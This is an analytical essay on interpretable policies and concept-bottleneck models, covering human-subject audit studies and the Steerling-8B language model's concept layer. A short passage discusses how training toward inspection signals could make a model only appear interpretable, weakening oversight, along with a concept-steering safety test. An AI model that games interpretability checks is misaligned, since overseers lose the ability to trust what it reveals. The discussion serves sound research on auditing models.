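*There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin, 2022) proves that a maze policy can be interpretable without losing performance. For a maze with k obstacles in d dimensions, some decision tree plays perfectly with a depth at most proportional to log k + 2^d. In a two-dimensional maze, doubling the number of obstacles therefore adds only a constant number of tests to each decision.

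This result is narrow because it proves only that such a tree exists, not that an agent would learn it, and it assumes that the agent knows its exact position. Kohler and colleagues also object that a policy isn't necessarily readable just because it is a tree.

The experimental claims need similar scrutiny. "On par" can mean several things, depending on the comparison and on where the concept values came from.

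| Result | Tasks | Compared with | Source of concept values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delfosse and colleagues | nine Atari games | pixel agents, 20 million frames | game memory |
| Ye and colleagues | three simple tasks, Pong, Boxing | policies given true concept values | predictor trained on the software's labels |
| Pravetz | Go on a 7×7 board | the same agents without a bottleneck | unnamed clusters |
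| Kohler and colleagues | Lunar Lander, Pong | larger policies and a target score | simulator or game memory |

Ye and colleagues' policies earned nearly 100% of the reference policy's reward, which shows that having to predict the concepts reduced performance almost not at all. This comparison doesn't measure how much performance was lost by using concepts, because the reference policy used the same list of concepts. In Pravetz's experiments, one type of agent seemed to perform better with the bottleneck, which Pravetz attributes to the comparison agent still making occasional random moves during testing.

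The SCoBot comparison includes pixel agents, but both types of agent had limited training. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that researchers often respond to scarce data by treating different situations as the same. A restricted agent has less to learn, so it can perform better early in training and fall behind once the unrestricted agent has trained enough.

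The claim that there is no trade-off is therefore true for some tasks and unproven for most. The best evidence for it comes from tasks that a person can describe completely in a short list, and for which software can supply the correct values. Performance dropped substantially when the list was incomplete, as with the bird classifier limited to 22 attributes.

A bottleneck can also improve performance when conditions change. *IronMan* (2026) describes a robot policy that compresses its visual input into a few learned values before acting. On altered versions of its training tasks, this policy succeeded more often than an ordinary policy without a bottleneck, which had a 73.4% success rate, at every bottleneck size and strength tested. Intermediate settings worked best, apparently because a loose bottleneck let irrelevant visual detail through and a tight one removed information the robot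 needed. But the learned values are unlabeled, so an auditor cannot interpret them directly.

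## What people do with few inputs and named concepts

A bottleneck that reduces performance is worthwhile only if people can use the information it exposes. Simulated corrections can't show whether they can, because a program supplies the true concept values, while a person may misread a concept or lose interest. The Pong audit can't show this either, because the auditors had built the agent. Several research groups have given simple or concept-based models to people who hadn't helped build them, and counted what those people got right.

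Most of these models were classifiers or price predictors, and most participants were using the model to do a job, not auditing it. The experiments still measure how well people do two audit tasks, predicting a model's output and noticing its errors, and people can get better at the first while getting worse at the second.

### Two features or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants in total. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear formula. One version of the formula used two features, number of bathrooms and floor area, and the other used eight, including maintenance fee and distance to the subway. Some participants saw the formula, and others saw only the price it produced. Everyone saw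 all eight facts about each apartment. The two versions gave the same rounded price for every apartment but one, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. The others guessed what the model would predict for an apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the selling price. People who saw the two-feature formula predicted its output best. The published test statistics imply a lead of about 0.9 standard deviations over the other groups, a large effect. The formula is easy to remember, since each bathroom adds $350,000 and each square foot adds $1,000.

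People who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst of the four groups at predicting the model's output, behind even those who never saw a formula. This is evidence against the idea that a linear action head is readable because a person can inspect every weight. Even a linear rule for Pong has 48 parameters, which makes it several times as long as the eight-feature formula.

Understanding the model better did not lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, the group with the visible two-feature formula followed its predictions no more closely than the group with the hidden eight-feature one, although in the first experiment people reported slightly more confidence in the simple visible model. Following the model more closely would have helped, because people's adjustments made their estimates less accurate than the model's on average.

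### Missing a large mistake

The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a bad prediction. Each had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other had three. Neither version of the formula accounts for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so the second and third bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price of the three-bathroom apartment. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not, even though the formula showed its cause.

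The two-bathroom apartment had been sold, so the researchers could compare people's estimates with its sale price. People without a model gave closer estimates than people with one.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not expected a visible formula to hamper people, and ran three more experiments to find out why it did. The last column of the table shows how much showing the formula changed the size of people's corrections to the three-bathroom price, in standard deviations calculated from the published test statistics.

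| Experiment | People | Change in the design | Effect of showing the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | none | 0.2 worse |
| 2 | 750 | prices cut to a tenth, near the US median | 0.3 worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | people estimated every price before meeting the model | no clear difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | people no longer guessed the model's output | 0.4 worse |
| 4, with warning | 403 | a message pointed out the odd mix of rooms | no clear difference |

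One possible cause was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people gave their own estimate while their guess of the model's estimate was still on the screen. People who could see the formula had guessed accurately, and because the model's estimate was far too high, so was their guess. But the fourth experiment removed the guessing step, and seeing the formula still made people's own estimates worse.

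The remaining explanation was information overload. A screen full of coefficients may keep people from noticing that an apartment is strange. The effect of the warning fits this explanation, since it removed the gap for the three-bathroom apartment and about halved it for an even odder one of only 350 square feet. However, telling people where to look would probably help whatever the cause, and somebody has to know in advance which cases are odd.

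These results are weaker evidence against readable models than they first appear. The researchers designed the odd apartments by reading the formula and seeing that it would overvalue bathrooms. They note that this flaw would have been harder to find in a black box. The experiments tested only people who priced twelve apartments for $2.50, which is a different task from studying a rule to find where it fails. For an auditor, the practical lesson is to study the rule first, then look at individual cases without the weights on the screen.

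### Concepts as a second opinion

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested concept bottlenecks on 705 people. Participants in one study sorted ten emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and those in the other sorted ten photographs of sparrows into two species. Each model had six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for sparrows. The researchers picked the items so that the model got eight of the ten right.

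Participants worked under one of four conditions. The first group had no AI support, the second saw only the model's answer, and the third saw the answer and the concepts the model had detected. The fourth group saw the same information as the third and could also switch each concept on or off to see whether the answer changed. The table shows how often participants' final answers were right.

| Items | No AI | Answer only | Answer and fixed concepts | Answer and editable concepts |
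|---|---|---|---|---|
| All emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| All sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |
| Sparrows the model got right | 74% | 85% | 90% | 89% |
| Sparrows the model got wrong | about 69% | about 55% | about 50% | 60% |

With emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of AI support than alone, and no kind was significantly better than another. With sparrows, only the two groups shown concepts did significantly better than people working alone, but they did not do significantly better than the group shown only the answer. Scores were two to four points higher when people saw the concepts as well as the answer, but the true benefit could be zero.

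The approximate figures in the last row are calculated from the two rows above it, and they matter most for an audit. People who saw fixed concepts seem to have done much worse than unaided people on the sparrows the model got wrong. They gained 16 points on the eight birds the model got right and lost about 19 on the other two, so the model helps overall only if it is usually right. If it had been right half the time and people had trusted it just as much, they would have done slightly worse with it than without it. None of the differences in the last row was statistically significant, since each person saw only two birds the model got wrong.

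The email results were more hopeful. When the model was wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, against 55% for people who saw only the answer. This is the best evidence in either study that concepts help people notice errors, but the difference was barely significant, and people with editable concepts, who saw everything the fixed-concept group saw, did not significantly beat the answer-only group. People with no AI also did about as well on these emails as the fixed-concept group, so seeing the concepts may only have kept people from being misled by the model's wrong answer.

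### Do people gain from editing concepts?

People who could edit concepts were more likely to change those the model had got wrong than those it had got right. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones. In the email study, the figures were 22% and 9%. But about a third of the people in each study never changed anything. The sparrow figures imply that those who did make changes corrected roughly half of the wrong values, whereas a simulated expert corrects all of them.

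Leaving out the 30 people who never clicked raises accuracy in the editable sparrow group from 83% to 86%, which is just significantly higher than the answer-only group's 79%. Bogani and colleagues treat active use as a condition for getting the full benefit, but people decided for themselves whether to click. The published figures imply that those who never did were right about 77% of the time. They had the same information as the fixed-concept group, which scored 82%, so they were probably less attentive to begin with. Excluding them removes weak participants from the editable group while similar people remain in the others.

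The researchers acknowledge this self-selection but doubt that it explains everything, because leaving out non-users brought no comparable gain with emails. Their own tables weaken that argument, since the exclusion also raised the email group's odds of being right, relative to no support, from 1.65 to 2.04. With sparrows, the odds rose from 1.98 to 2.69. Random assignment protects only the comparison between whole groups, in which editable concepts beat fixed ones by one point with sparrows and did no better with emails.

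Bogani and colleagues suggest that editing works better when concepts are objective and the task is unfamiliar. Their measurements support the part about objectivity. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently, they agreed on 90% of the sparrow labels but only 74% of the email labels. Participants can hardly correct the model about whether an email has an "operational tone" if the researchers themselves can't agree on it.

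A simpler explanation is that correcting concepts could fix nearly all of the sparrow model's mistakes but very few of the email model's, however well people did it. Given true concept values, the sparrow model's label predictor classified every test image correctly, compared with 81.4% when it used predicted values. The email model scored 93% with true values and 92.3% with predicted ones. A designer can make this comparison without any participants before asking auditors to correct concepts.

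The display also showed each concept only as detected or not detected, while the label predictor received soft values. The instructions warned participants that the same set of detected concepts could lead to different answers. Anyone trying to learn the model's rule from the boxes therefore lacked some of the information the predictor used.

In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow data, people who could not edit the concepts seemed less willing to accept a correct answer when more of the concepts shown beside it were wrong, but people who could edit them showed no such tendency. The effect was small and no image had more than two wrong concepts, so this is only a hint that an auditor might raise a false alarm over a concept error that does not affect the output.

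In the sparrow study, the researchers excluded 38% of recruits, mostly for failing attention checks, and 130 of the 196 people who failed had no AI support. They filled the depleted groups by assigning the last 151 recruits to particular conditions instead of at random. Results from the first 400 recruits alone were the same. If the checks removed careless people, they removed more from the unaided group, which would make the benefit of AI support look smaller than it was.

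### Doctors and blackjack players

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) reported two smaller studies in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. In the first, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology each looked at ten skin images and decided whether each showed melanoma or a harmless growth. The model had 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", each with a slider the doctors could move. The model was right on seven of the ten images.

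In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that read the cards and recommended a move. Its concepts included the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. This is close to a concept-bottleneck policy, although the model learned its moves from a strategy guide and not from reward. One version chose the right move on 98.9% of test hands. The other had a concept accuracy of 96.4%, which would reassure most auditors, but it chose the right move on only 81.3% of hands because it had trained on a deck in which the aces and sevens looked different.

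Furby and colleagues used agreement with the model as a measure of trust. Blackjack players agreed with the model's first recommendation about equally often whether they edited a concept (76.7% of moves) or not (77.1%). The researchers conclude that editing increases agreement, but they counted a match with any recommendation the model gave, before or after the edit. This gave players two chances to agree when their edit changed the recommendation, and raised agreement on moves with edits to 86.7%. A match after an edit need not show trust, because the player may have adjusted the sliders until the model gave the move they wanted.

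Doctors agreed with the model less often on images where they had edited concepts. They agreed with it on 81.8% of the images they left unedited, although it was right on only 70% of all images. Furby and colleagues read this as over-trust, which editing helps to correct. They may be right, since a doctor who made no mistakes would have agreed with the model on 70% of all images. But doctors presumably edited concepts when the model's answer looked wrong, so the model was probably right more often on the images they left unedited.

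Editing did not significantly improve accuracy in either study. The doctors who edited concepts were right 78.6% of the time, and the others 78.0%. The table gives the share of correct blackjack moves in the groups that did not also see importance maps.

| What players saw | With the accurate model | With the inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
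| Sliders as well, but never used | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Sliders as well, and used | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Showing the concepts helped (one-tailed p = 0.042). The sliders may have helped players with the inaccurate model, where one would expect corrections to matter, but each condition had only 13 people, and players chose whether to use the sliders. With the accurate model, everyone would have done better by accepting its recommendations, as with the apartment prices.

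People's corrections also helped much less than simulated ones do. They often made the concept values more accurate, but the model's own answers mostly did not improve, except in the inaccurate blackjack model. Only 14 of the doctors' 93 edits changed the diagnosis.

People seem to have made many of their edits to test how the model responded, as an auditor would, rather than to correct it. About half of the doctors' edits and two thirds of the blackjack players' were what the researchers call feature adjustments, such as moving a slider partway or moving the same one repeatedly. People made fewer of these as they gained experience. Neither study asked participants to predict what the model would do afterwards, so nobody knows what they learned from these edits.

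### How many concepts can people use?

Before people can correct concepts, they have to recognise them. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, measured how well 125 crowd workers did this. Three groups saw photographs of scenes, such as bedrooms, and ticked the concepts present from a list of 8, 16 or 32. The software added up the weights of the ticked concepts to score four possible categories, and participants then guessed which one the model had chosen. A fourth group saw ten example images for each category instead of concepts.

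| Explanation | Present concepts recognised | Model's answer predicted | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | not applicable | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

For the concept groups, the second column of percentages shows how often the highest-scoring category matched the model's answer. The researchers chose only images for which perfect ticking would have given 100%, so people's mistakes in recognising concepts lowered this figure by about 35 points, even with a short list and software to do the arithmetic. Simulated interventions leave out this loss.

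The concept lists were hardly better than example images at helping people predict the model's output, and they took longer to use. The model was an ordinary scene classifier with a linear explanation fitted afterwards, not a concept bottleneck. However, a bottleneck with a linear label predictor would produce the same kind of list.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts, and later designers have followed this advice. The limit is based mainly on what people said they preferred. When people chose between lists of different lengths and accuracies, 82% picked 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% picked 64. The recognition test went no higher than 32 concepts, and performance had already dropped between 8 and 16. So the number of concepts people can use well is probably lower than the 32 they say they will accept. The researchers add that developers debugging a model might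 accept longer lists than crowd workers do.

Concept policies often exceed this limit. Raman and colleagues' main Pong policies use 57 yes/no concepts. A person checking them at the 32-concept group's pace would need about 80 seconds per frame.

### Faults that nobody has mentioned

The people in all these studies knew what a mistake would look like, because they knew what a sparrow or a good blackjack hand was. An auditor searching for a shortcut doesn't know what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested this situation with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model.

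The researchers trained image classifiers to rely on a planted signal: a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Participants then judged whether a dog-breed classifier was reliable enough to recommend for use. The researchers warned one group about possible false signals but not the other. Some participants saw importance maps, some saw the training images that had most influenced the model, and some saw scores for how strongly the output depended on named concepts. A control group saw only the model's predictions.

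None of the explanations helped people find the fault if they had received no warning. Among those who had been warned, only the concept scores helped, and only for signals a person could see.

These explanations described ordinary networks after training. A concept bottleneck might do better, since its output actually depends on the values in the concept layer. But it would probably share the main limitation of the concept scores, which can reveal reliance on a hospital tag only if someone has listed "hospital tag" as a concept. If a designer leaves out the concept behind a shortcut, the policy may still use the shortcut through leakage or a proxy, and the auditor will see only concept names that look harmless.

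Adebayo and colleagues also found that importance maps could suggest that a model relied on a planted signal when it did not. Auditors need to avoid these false alarms as well as missed faults, but most of the other experiments here did not count false alarms.

### Judging an agent from a readable rule

Experiments on agents that act over many steps are rarer. In one of the most relevant, *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to check formal specifications, which are logical rules about what an agent must and must not do over time. The rules were for a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. A rule might require an agent to reach the flag within a certain time and always stay away from opponents. Participants judged whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win. If they said no, they chose whether this was because no plan could obey the rule or because a plan could obey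 it and still lose.

People judged the rules correctly 45% of the time. Half of the rules were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. People answered "valid" more often than not, both for valid rules and for rules that allowed the agent to lose, which are the ones an auditor most needs to catch. They were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

The rules were short, with between 17 and 49 symbols, and the opponents never moved. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they also tended to be overconfident. Siu and colleagues presented each rule as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree, and found no significant difference between the three formats. They could have missed a difference of a few points, but the decision tree clearly did not make the task easy.

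A decision-tree policy should be easier to read than these rules because it gives one action for each situation, whereas a rule about plans leaves many actions open. But to know whether the policy ever fails, the reader has to do more than follow one path through the tree. They have to work out what happens over hundreds of steps, which Siu and colleagues' participants could not do. Even in the 31-node Pong tree, finding the flaw took a logic solver.

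Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that had described formal specifications as interpretable. None of them had tested the claim on people.

Other studies of agents have asked people easier questions. In *Learning to Explain*, Ji, Li and colleagues trained Atari agents that mark parts of the screen with named concepts, such as "ball" or "enemy". Thirty participants watched videos and said what each agent seemed to attend to and which style of explanation they preferred. More than 70% preferred the concept explanations to three alternatives. In Pong, people thought the agent attended to exactly the objects they considered important: the player, the ball and the opponent.

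This agreement is partly built in, because the researchers trained the agents to match human annotations of what matters. By their measure, one of the ordinary importance maps did equally well in Pong. An explanation trained to look sensible could also be a poor tool for finding bad reasons. The importance maps of the Pong agents that relied on the opponent also looked sensible. As intended, the study by Ji and colleagues measured whether explanations matched people's expectations, but it didn't test whether people could predict the agent or find a fault in it.

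In *State2Explanation*, Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) used a separate model to match each situation and action to a concept-based explanation. People who received these explanations became significantly better at Connect 4 and Lunar Lander. According to Bogani and colleagues, participants played alone, then with explanations, then alone again, with 15 people per condition. The result shows that people can learn concepts about a sequence of decisions and apply them later. But better play is weak evidence that players understand the agent, because hearing that a move blocks three in a row can help them even if the agent chose the move for another reason.

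Human experiments provide the least evidence about policies. The blackjack study, which comes closest to testing a concept-bottleneck policy, had 13 people per condition and measured how well they played. None of these experiments compared how well people find faults in bottlenecked and ordinary policies, and none had participants repair a policy and check the result.

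## Concept layers inside large language models

Six concepts were enough to tell two species of sparrow apart, but a language model needs far more because it may have to write about anything. A language model is also a kind of policy because it receives text and chooses the next token (a word or piece of a word). A software agent built on the model acts by writing tokens.

Early designs kept their lists of concepts short by limiting the model to a narrow task. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues presented Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models at ICLR 2025, using concepts that ChatGPT had proposed for sorting reviews and news stories, such as "sport" and "business". Guide Labs' technical report *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes such lists as good but far too narrow for training a general model. It also mentions concept layers in protein language models, which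 are much smaller than the company's own model and have far fewer concepts.

That model is Steerling-8B, whose weights the company released in February 2026. It has about 8 billion parameters and 134,928 concepts. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes it as the largest public language model that is interpretable by design.

### How Steerling splits a prediction

Steerling's 32 transformer layers turn the text into a hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers for each position. An ordinary model combines this list with a fixed set of output weights to give every possible token a score, called a logit. Steerling first splits the hidden state h into three parts:

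h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is a weighted sum of the directions of 33,732 labelled concepts. Each direction is also a list of 4,096 numbers, and its weight is the concept's activation, which a small network computes on a scale from 0 to 1. The second part, u, is computed in the same way from 101,196 unlabelled concepts that the model learns during training. The correction term ε is whatever remains after k and u.

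If W_y holds the output weights for token y, its logit is

k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

A person can therefore split any logit exactly into contributions from individual concepts and the correction. At most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts contribute to each token.

The sum is exact even when the labelled part is badly wrong, because the correction ε is defined as whatever remains, h − k − u. Suppose a token's logit is 9, with 3 from labelled concepts, 5 from unlabelled ones and 1 from the correction. If the labelled part contributed −4 instead, the correction would become 8 and the total would still be 9. Guide Labs notes in an appendix that the three parts always add up to the original hidden state. Unless somebody intervenes, the output weights therefore receive exactly what they would receive without a concept layer, so Steerling has no bottleneck in the strict sense. How much its concepts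 matter depends on how training divides the hidden state among the three parts.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier, stricter design with no correction term and reports that it performed almost as well as an ordinary model. In the later report's test with models of about 1 billion parameters, however, leaving out the correction lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, from about 36% to 31%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance without the correction, which the developers kept.

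### Where 33,732 labels come from

Guide Labs built an automated pipeline called Atlas to label a trillion tokens, which was too many to label by hand. Atlas cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each, and a language model tagged every chunk. Atlas then grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones, named the rest and merged near-duplicates, leaving about 33,600 topics. The developers added about 80 labels for tone, 38 for demographic references and 8 that they call alignment-relevant. A smaller model then applied the whole list to 11 billion chunks.

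The concepts the smaller model predicted were somewhat worse labels than those derived directly from the tags. When a language model rated how well concepts fitted their chunks on a scale from 1 to 5, the predicted concepts averaged 2.94 and those derived from the tags averaged 3.50.

Nine annotators looked at words typical of 100 concepts and tried to name what the words had in common. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and an incoherent list in 17%. In a second round, with 34 concepts, eight annotators gave Atlas's names an average rating of 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people 3.50. So most of Atlas's names suit the words they describe, but this study doesn't test whether the model's activations follow the names.

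The larger problem for an audit is that more than 99% of the labels are topics, such as "infant feeding nutrition" or "blockchain-based digital assets". They describe what a passage is about, while an auditor mostly wants to know what the model is doing with it. Julius Adebayo, who runs Guide Labs, also led the 2022 study in which concept scores helped people find a hidden fault only if they had been warned about it. A list of 33,732 concepts is more likely to include the right one, but somebody still has to think of looking for it.

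### Training the labelled and unlabelled parts

Steerling is a diffusion language model that fills in text in blocks of 64 tokens instead of strictly from left to right. Its training minimises the sum of four losses, the first of which is the error in restoring masked tokens.

The second loss compares the labelled concepts with Atlas's labels. Those labels apply to a whole chunk, so training combines a concept's activations k_t at the individual tokens into the probability that it appears at least once:

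1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − k_n)

An activation of 0.95 at one token and 0 everywhere else gives 0.95, and so does an activation of 0.02 at each of 150 tokens. The loss is the same in both cases, although an auditor could point to the token that expresses the concept in the first case but not in the second.

The third loss trains the unlabelled concepts to reproduce what remains of the hidden state after subtracting the labelled part, which makes them a side channel for everything the labels miss. The fourth loss discourages overlap by penalising correlation between the two parts, but it detects only linear relationships. For example, an unlabelled value that rose whenever a labelled concept was either very weak or very strong could carry information about that concept without correlating with it.

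To limit leakage, the training program at first replaces the model's labelled activations with the true labels. By the end of pretraining it does this half the time, and it then phases the labels out so that the finished model relies on its own predictions. In the billion-parameter tests, Guide Labs had a language model rate how well the tokens each concept favours match its name. The rating reached about 3.7 out of 5 when the program kept using true labels half the time, but stalled near 2.6 when it stopped using them early. The model predicted text equally well in both cases, so the usual benchmarks would not have revealed the poorer match between concepts and their names.

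### What share runs through named concepts

The company's main evidence that the concepts matter is a measure it calls concept contribution:

(|k·W_y| + |u·W_y|) / (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), put the share at over 84%, and the technical report puts it at 87.6%. The August version of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports 89.3% after further training to follow instructions.

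All three figures pool the labelled and unlabelled concepts, so they don't show how much each group contributes, which is what an auditor would ask first. A model in which labelled concepts contributed 80% and unlabelled ones 8% would get about the same score as a model with those proportions reversed. There are three times as many unlabelled concepts as labelled ones, and four times as many can contribute to a token.

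A high share also doesn't mean that the concepts determine which token the model picks. What counts there is the difference between logits:

| Token | From concepts | From correction | Logit | Concept share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "buy" | 10.0 | 1.5 | 11.5 | 87% |
| "sell" | 10.5 | 0.5 | 11.0 | 95% |

In this invented example, about nine tenths of each logit comes from the concepts, which favour "sell", but the correction changes the choice to "buy". The measure also ignores signs, so a labelled contribution of +10 and an unlabelled one of −10 count as 20 even though they cancel out.

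A removal test is more informative because it shows whether the output changes. When it released the model, Guide Labs reported that removing the correction after training had only a small effect on several benchmarks. That is decent evidence that the correction contributes little to performance on those tasks. The result is hard to square with the billion-parameter test, though the two differ in scale, and removing a term after training differs from training without it. Neither test separates the effect of named concepts from that of unnamed ones. To do that, researchers would have to remove the unnamed concepts as well and measure what the model could still do.

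The developers reply that unlabelled concepts can often be understood after training. In Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, labelled concepts mostly score between 0.35 and 0.45 for coherence and unlabelled ones between 0.20 and 0.30, with a lot of overlap. Some unlabelled concepts probably correspond to something a person would recognise. But a name chosen after training is a guess about what the concept tracks, as were the names for the clusters in the Go-playing agents, and with 101,196 unlabelled concepts, nobody will check more than a small sample.

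### Performance against ordinary models

The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks for the base models and on six, some of them different, for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Training compute | Base model | Instruction version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 54.7 |
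| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 | not reported |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 55.4 |

Guide Labs concludes that the base model scores within about 10% of its peers on average and higher than those with similar compute. The first claim is roughly right. The second holds for LLaMA2 and DeepSeek but not for LLaDA, which is the closest comparison because it is also a diffusion model. LLaDA scored ten points higher with about twice the compute, and the gap between the instruction versions is 21 points.

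It's hard to say how much of that gap the concept layer caused. The models differ in training data, and the developers blame some of Steerling's weaknesses on training with too little mathematics and code and on masking too much of the text late in pretraining. The best comparison would be with a model trained the same way as Steerling but without the concept layer.

### Does readability improve with scale?

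Guide Labs trained small models in matched pairs, with and without a concept layer, for both diffusion models and the more common kind that writes from left to right. In the left-to-right models, ten times the compute cut the loss by about 13% without a concept layer and 15% with one. The steeper fall reflects a disadvantage in the smallest concept models rather than a benefit of the layer. The concept list stays the same length at every size, so it accounts for 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model and about 4% in Steerling. Guide Labs says the concept layer raises the loss by a small fixed amount that doesn't grow with scale, which is a fair reading of these runs.

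The four compute budgets plotted for the concept models run from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 30, although the report describes the experiments as spanning three orders of magnitude. Steerling used roughly 250 times the largest of these budgets. The fitted curve still predicted Steerling's loss fairly well, at 2.61 against an actual 2.72.

The bolder claim is that larger models become easier to understand. It rests on four measures: the error in detecting labelled concepts, the overlap between labelled and unlabelled parts, the pooled concept share, and how well each concept's favoured tokens match its name. All four improved with compute, although the fitted curves explain only 50% to 73% of the variation between models. Training directly minimises the first two, so their improvement is unsurprising. The fourth is better evidence because none of the training losses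 target it.

Some results point the other way. Using a different measure, Ismail and colleagues had found that concept detection stayed flat across model sizes. In the final third of Steerling's pretraining, the overlap between labelled and unlabelled parts rose sharply, which made them harder to separate. Further training reduced the overlap to 1.55, but Madsen and colleagues report that it rose to 2.86 when the model was trained to follow instructions. They are unsure why this training, which makes the model more usable as an assistant, increased the overlap.

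The four measures show that the concept layer increasingly does what its designers trained it to do. An audit requires this, but it is far from enough to make the layer easy to understand. None of the measures involves a person predicting the model's output or finding a fault in it.

### What a linear last step leaves out

In one of the report's own examples, a user asks, "Should I put all my savings into one stock?" Steerling answers that this is risky and recommends diversifying. The strongest concepts an auditor would see behind part of the answer include "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets", "Retail Speculative Trading" and "Second-Person Address".

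These four concepts are sensible, but a reply urging the user to buy a single stock might well activate the same ones. They identify the subject and manner of the answer, but not why the model gave one piece of advice rather than the other. Any weighing of considerations happened in the 32 transformer layers before the concept layer. Similarly, a concept called "multiplication" might explain why a model writes a number after "17 × 6 =", but the model has to compute 102 before the concept layer.

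Guide Labs acknowledges this limit, writing that inherent interpretability "does not mean total mechanistic transparency". The same limit explains why the design adds few parameters. The developers expect the concept layer to take up less than 1% of the parameters in a frontier-sized model, because the list of concepts stays the same length while the network in front of it grows. As that network grows, the part of the computation that the concepts don't explain grows too.

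The company also offers to trace outputs back to the training data. The method retrieves training passages that resemble the output, and the technical report states that it does not claim those passages influenced the output. Guide Labs' publicity piece *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) claims more, describing harmful outputs as traced "directly to their training sources". For a sentence about proving that the square root of 2 is irrational, the passages it displays include the opening of a piece called "Changing culture through language".

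A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises a different objection, that training activations to match labels could make the model look interpretable without the labels having any causal effect on its decisions. The post calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", in which developers optimise the signal that people would use to inspect the model.

Setting a concept to zero while holding the other two parts fixed changes the logit by exactly that concept's contribution, so the objection is too strong if taken literally. But the auditor has to hold the correction fixed, because recomputing it from the hidden state would cancel the edit completely. Exact arithmetic at the last step also can't rule out the more serious worry that the transformer layers determine the output and the concept layer then attaches plausible topics to it.

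### Steering as a reply

Guide Labs tested whether the concepts influence what the model writes by adding a concept's direction to the hidden state. A language model then scored the resulting text from 0 to 2, once for how clearly it expressed the concept and once for quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, so it is low if either average is low.

| Condition | Concept | Quality | Combined |
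|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After further training, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

The directions have the effects their names suggest, which counts against the labels being arbitrary. But asking for a concept in the prompt worked about as well overall as using its direction. In the pretrained model, roughly a third of the concepts never became active, no matter how strongly the developers pushed them.

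The improvement in the last row is weak evidence about how the model normally works. During the further training, the developers injected concepts and trained the model to respond by activating them and favouring their typical words. A model can learn that response without using the concepts to produce its ordinary sentences. The injection also begins in earlier layers, before the hidden state is split, so it tests the concept's direction more than the three-part account of a prediction.

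The company's safety test has a similar weakness. It used a sample of prompts about weapons, self-harm and other dangerous subjects, and concept control cut the share that produced harmful answers from 80% to 29%. Guide Labs says it both suppressed concepts behind the harmful answer and copied in the pattern of activations that goes with "I cannot help with that." The second method can produce a refusal even if nobody understands why the model was going to answer. The test used only harmful prompts, so it doesn't show how often the controls would block a reasonable request. The company says it has only begun to stress-test the approach.

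### An outside test with doctors' cases

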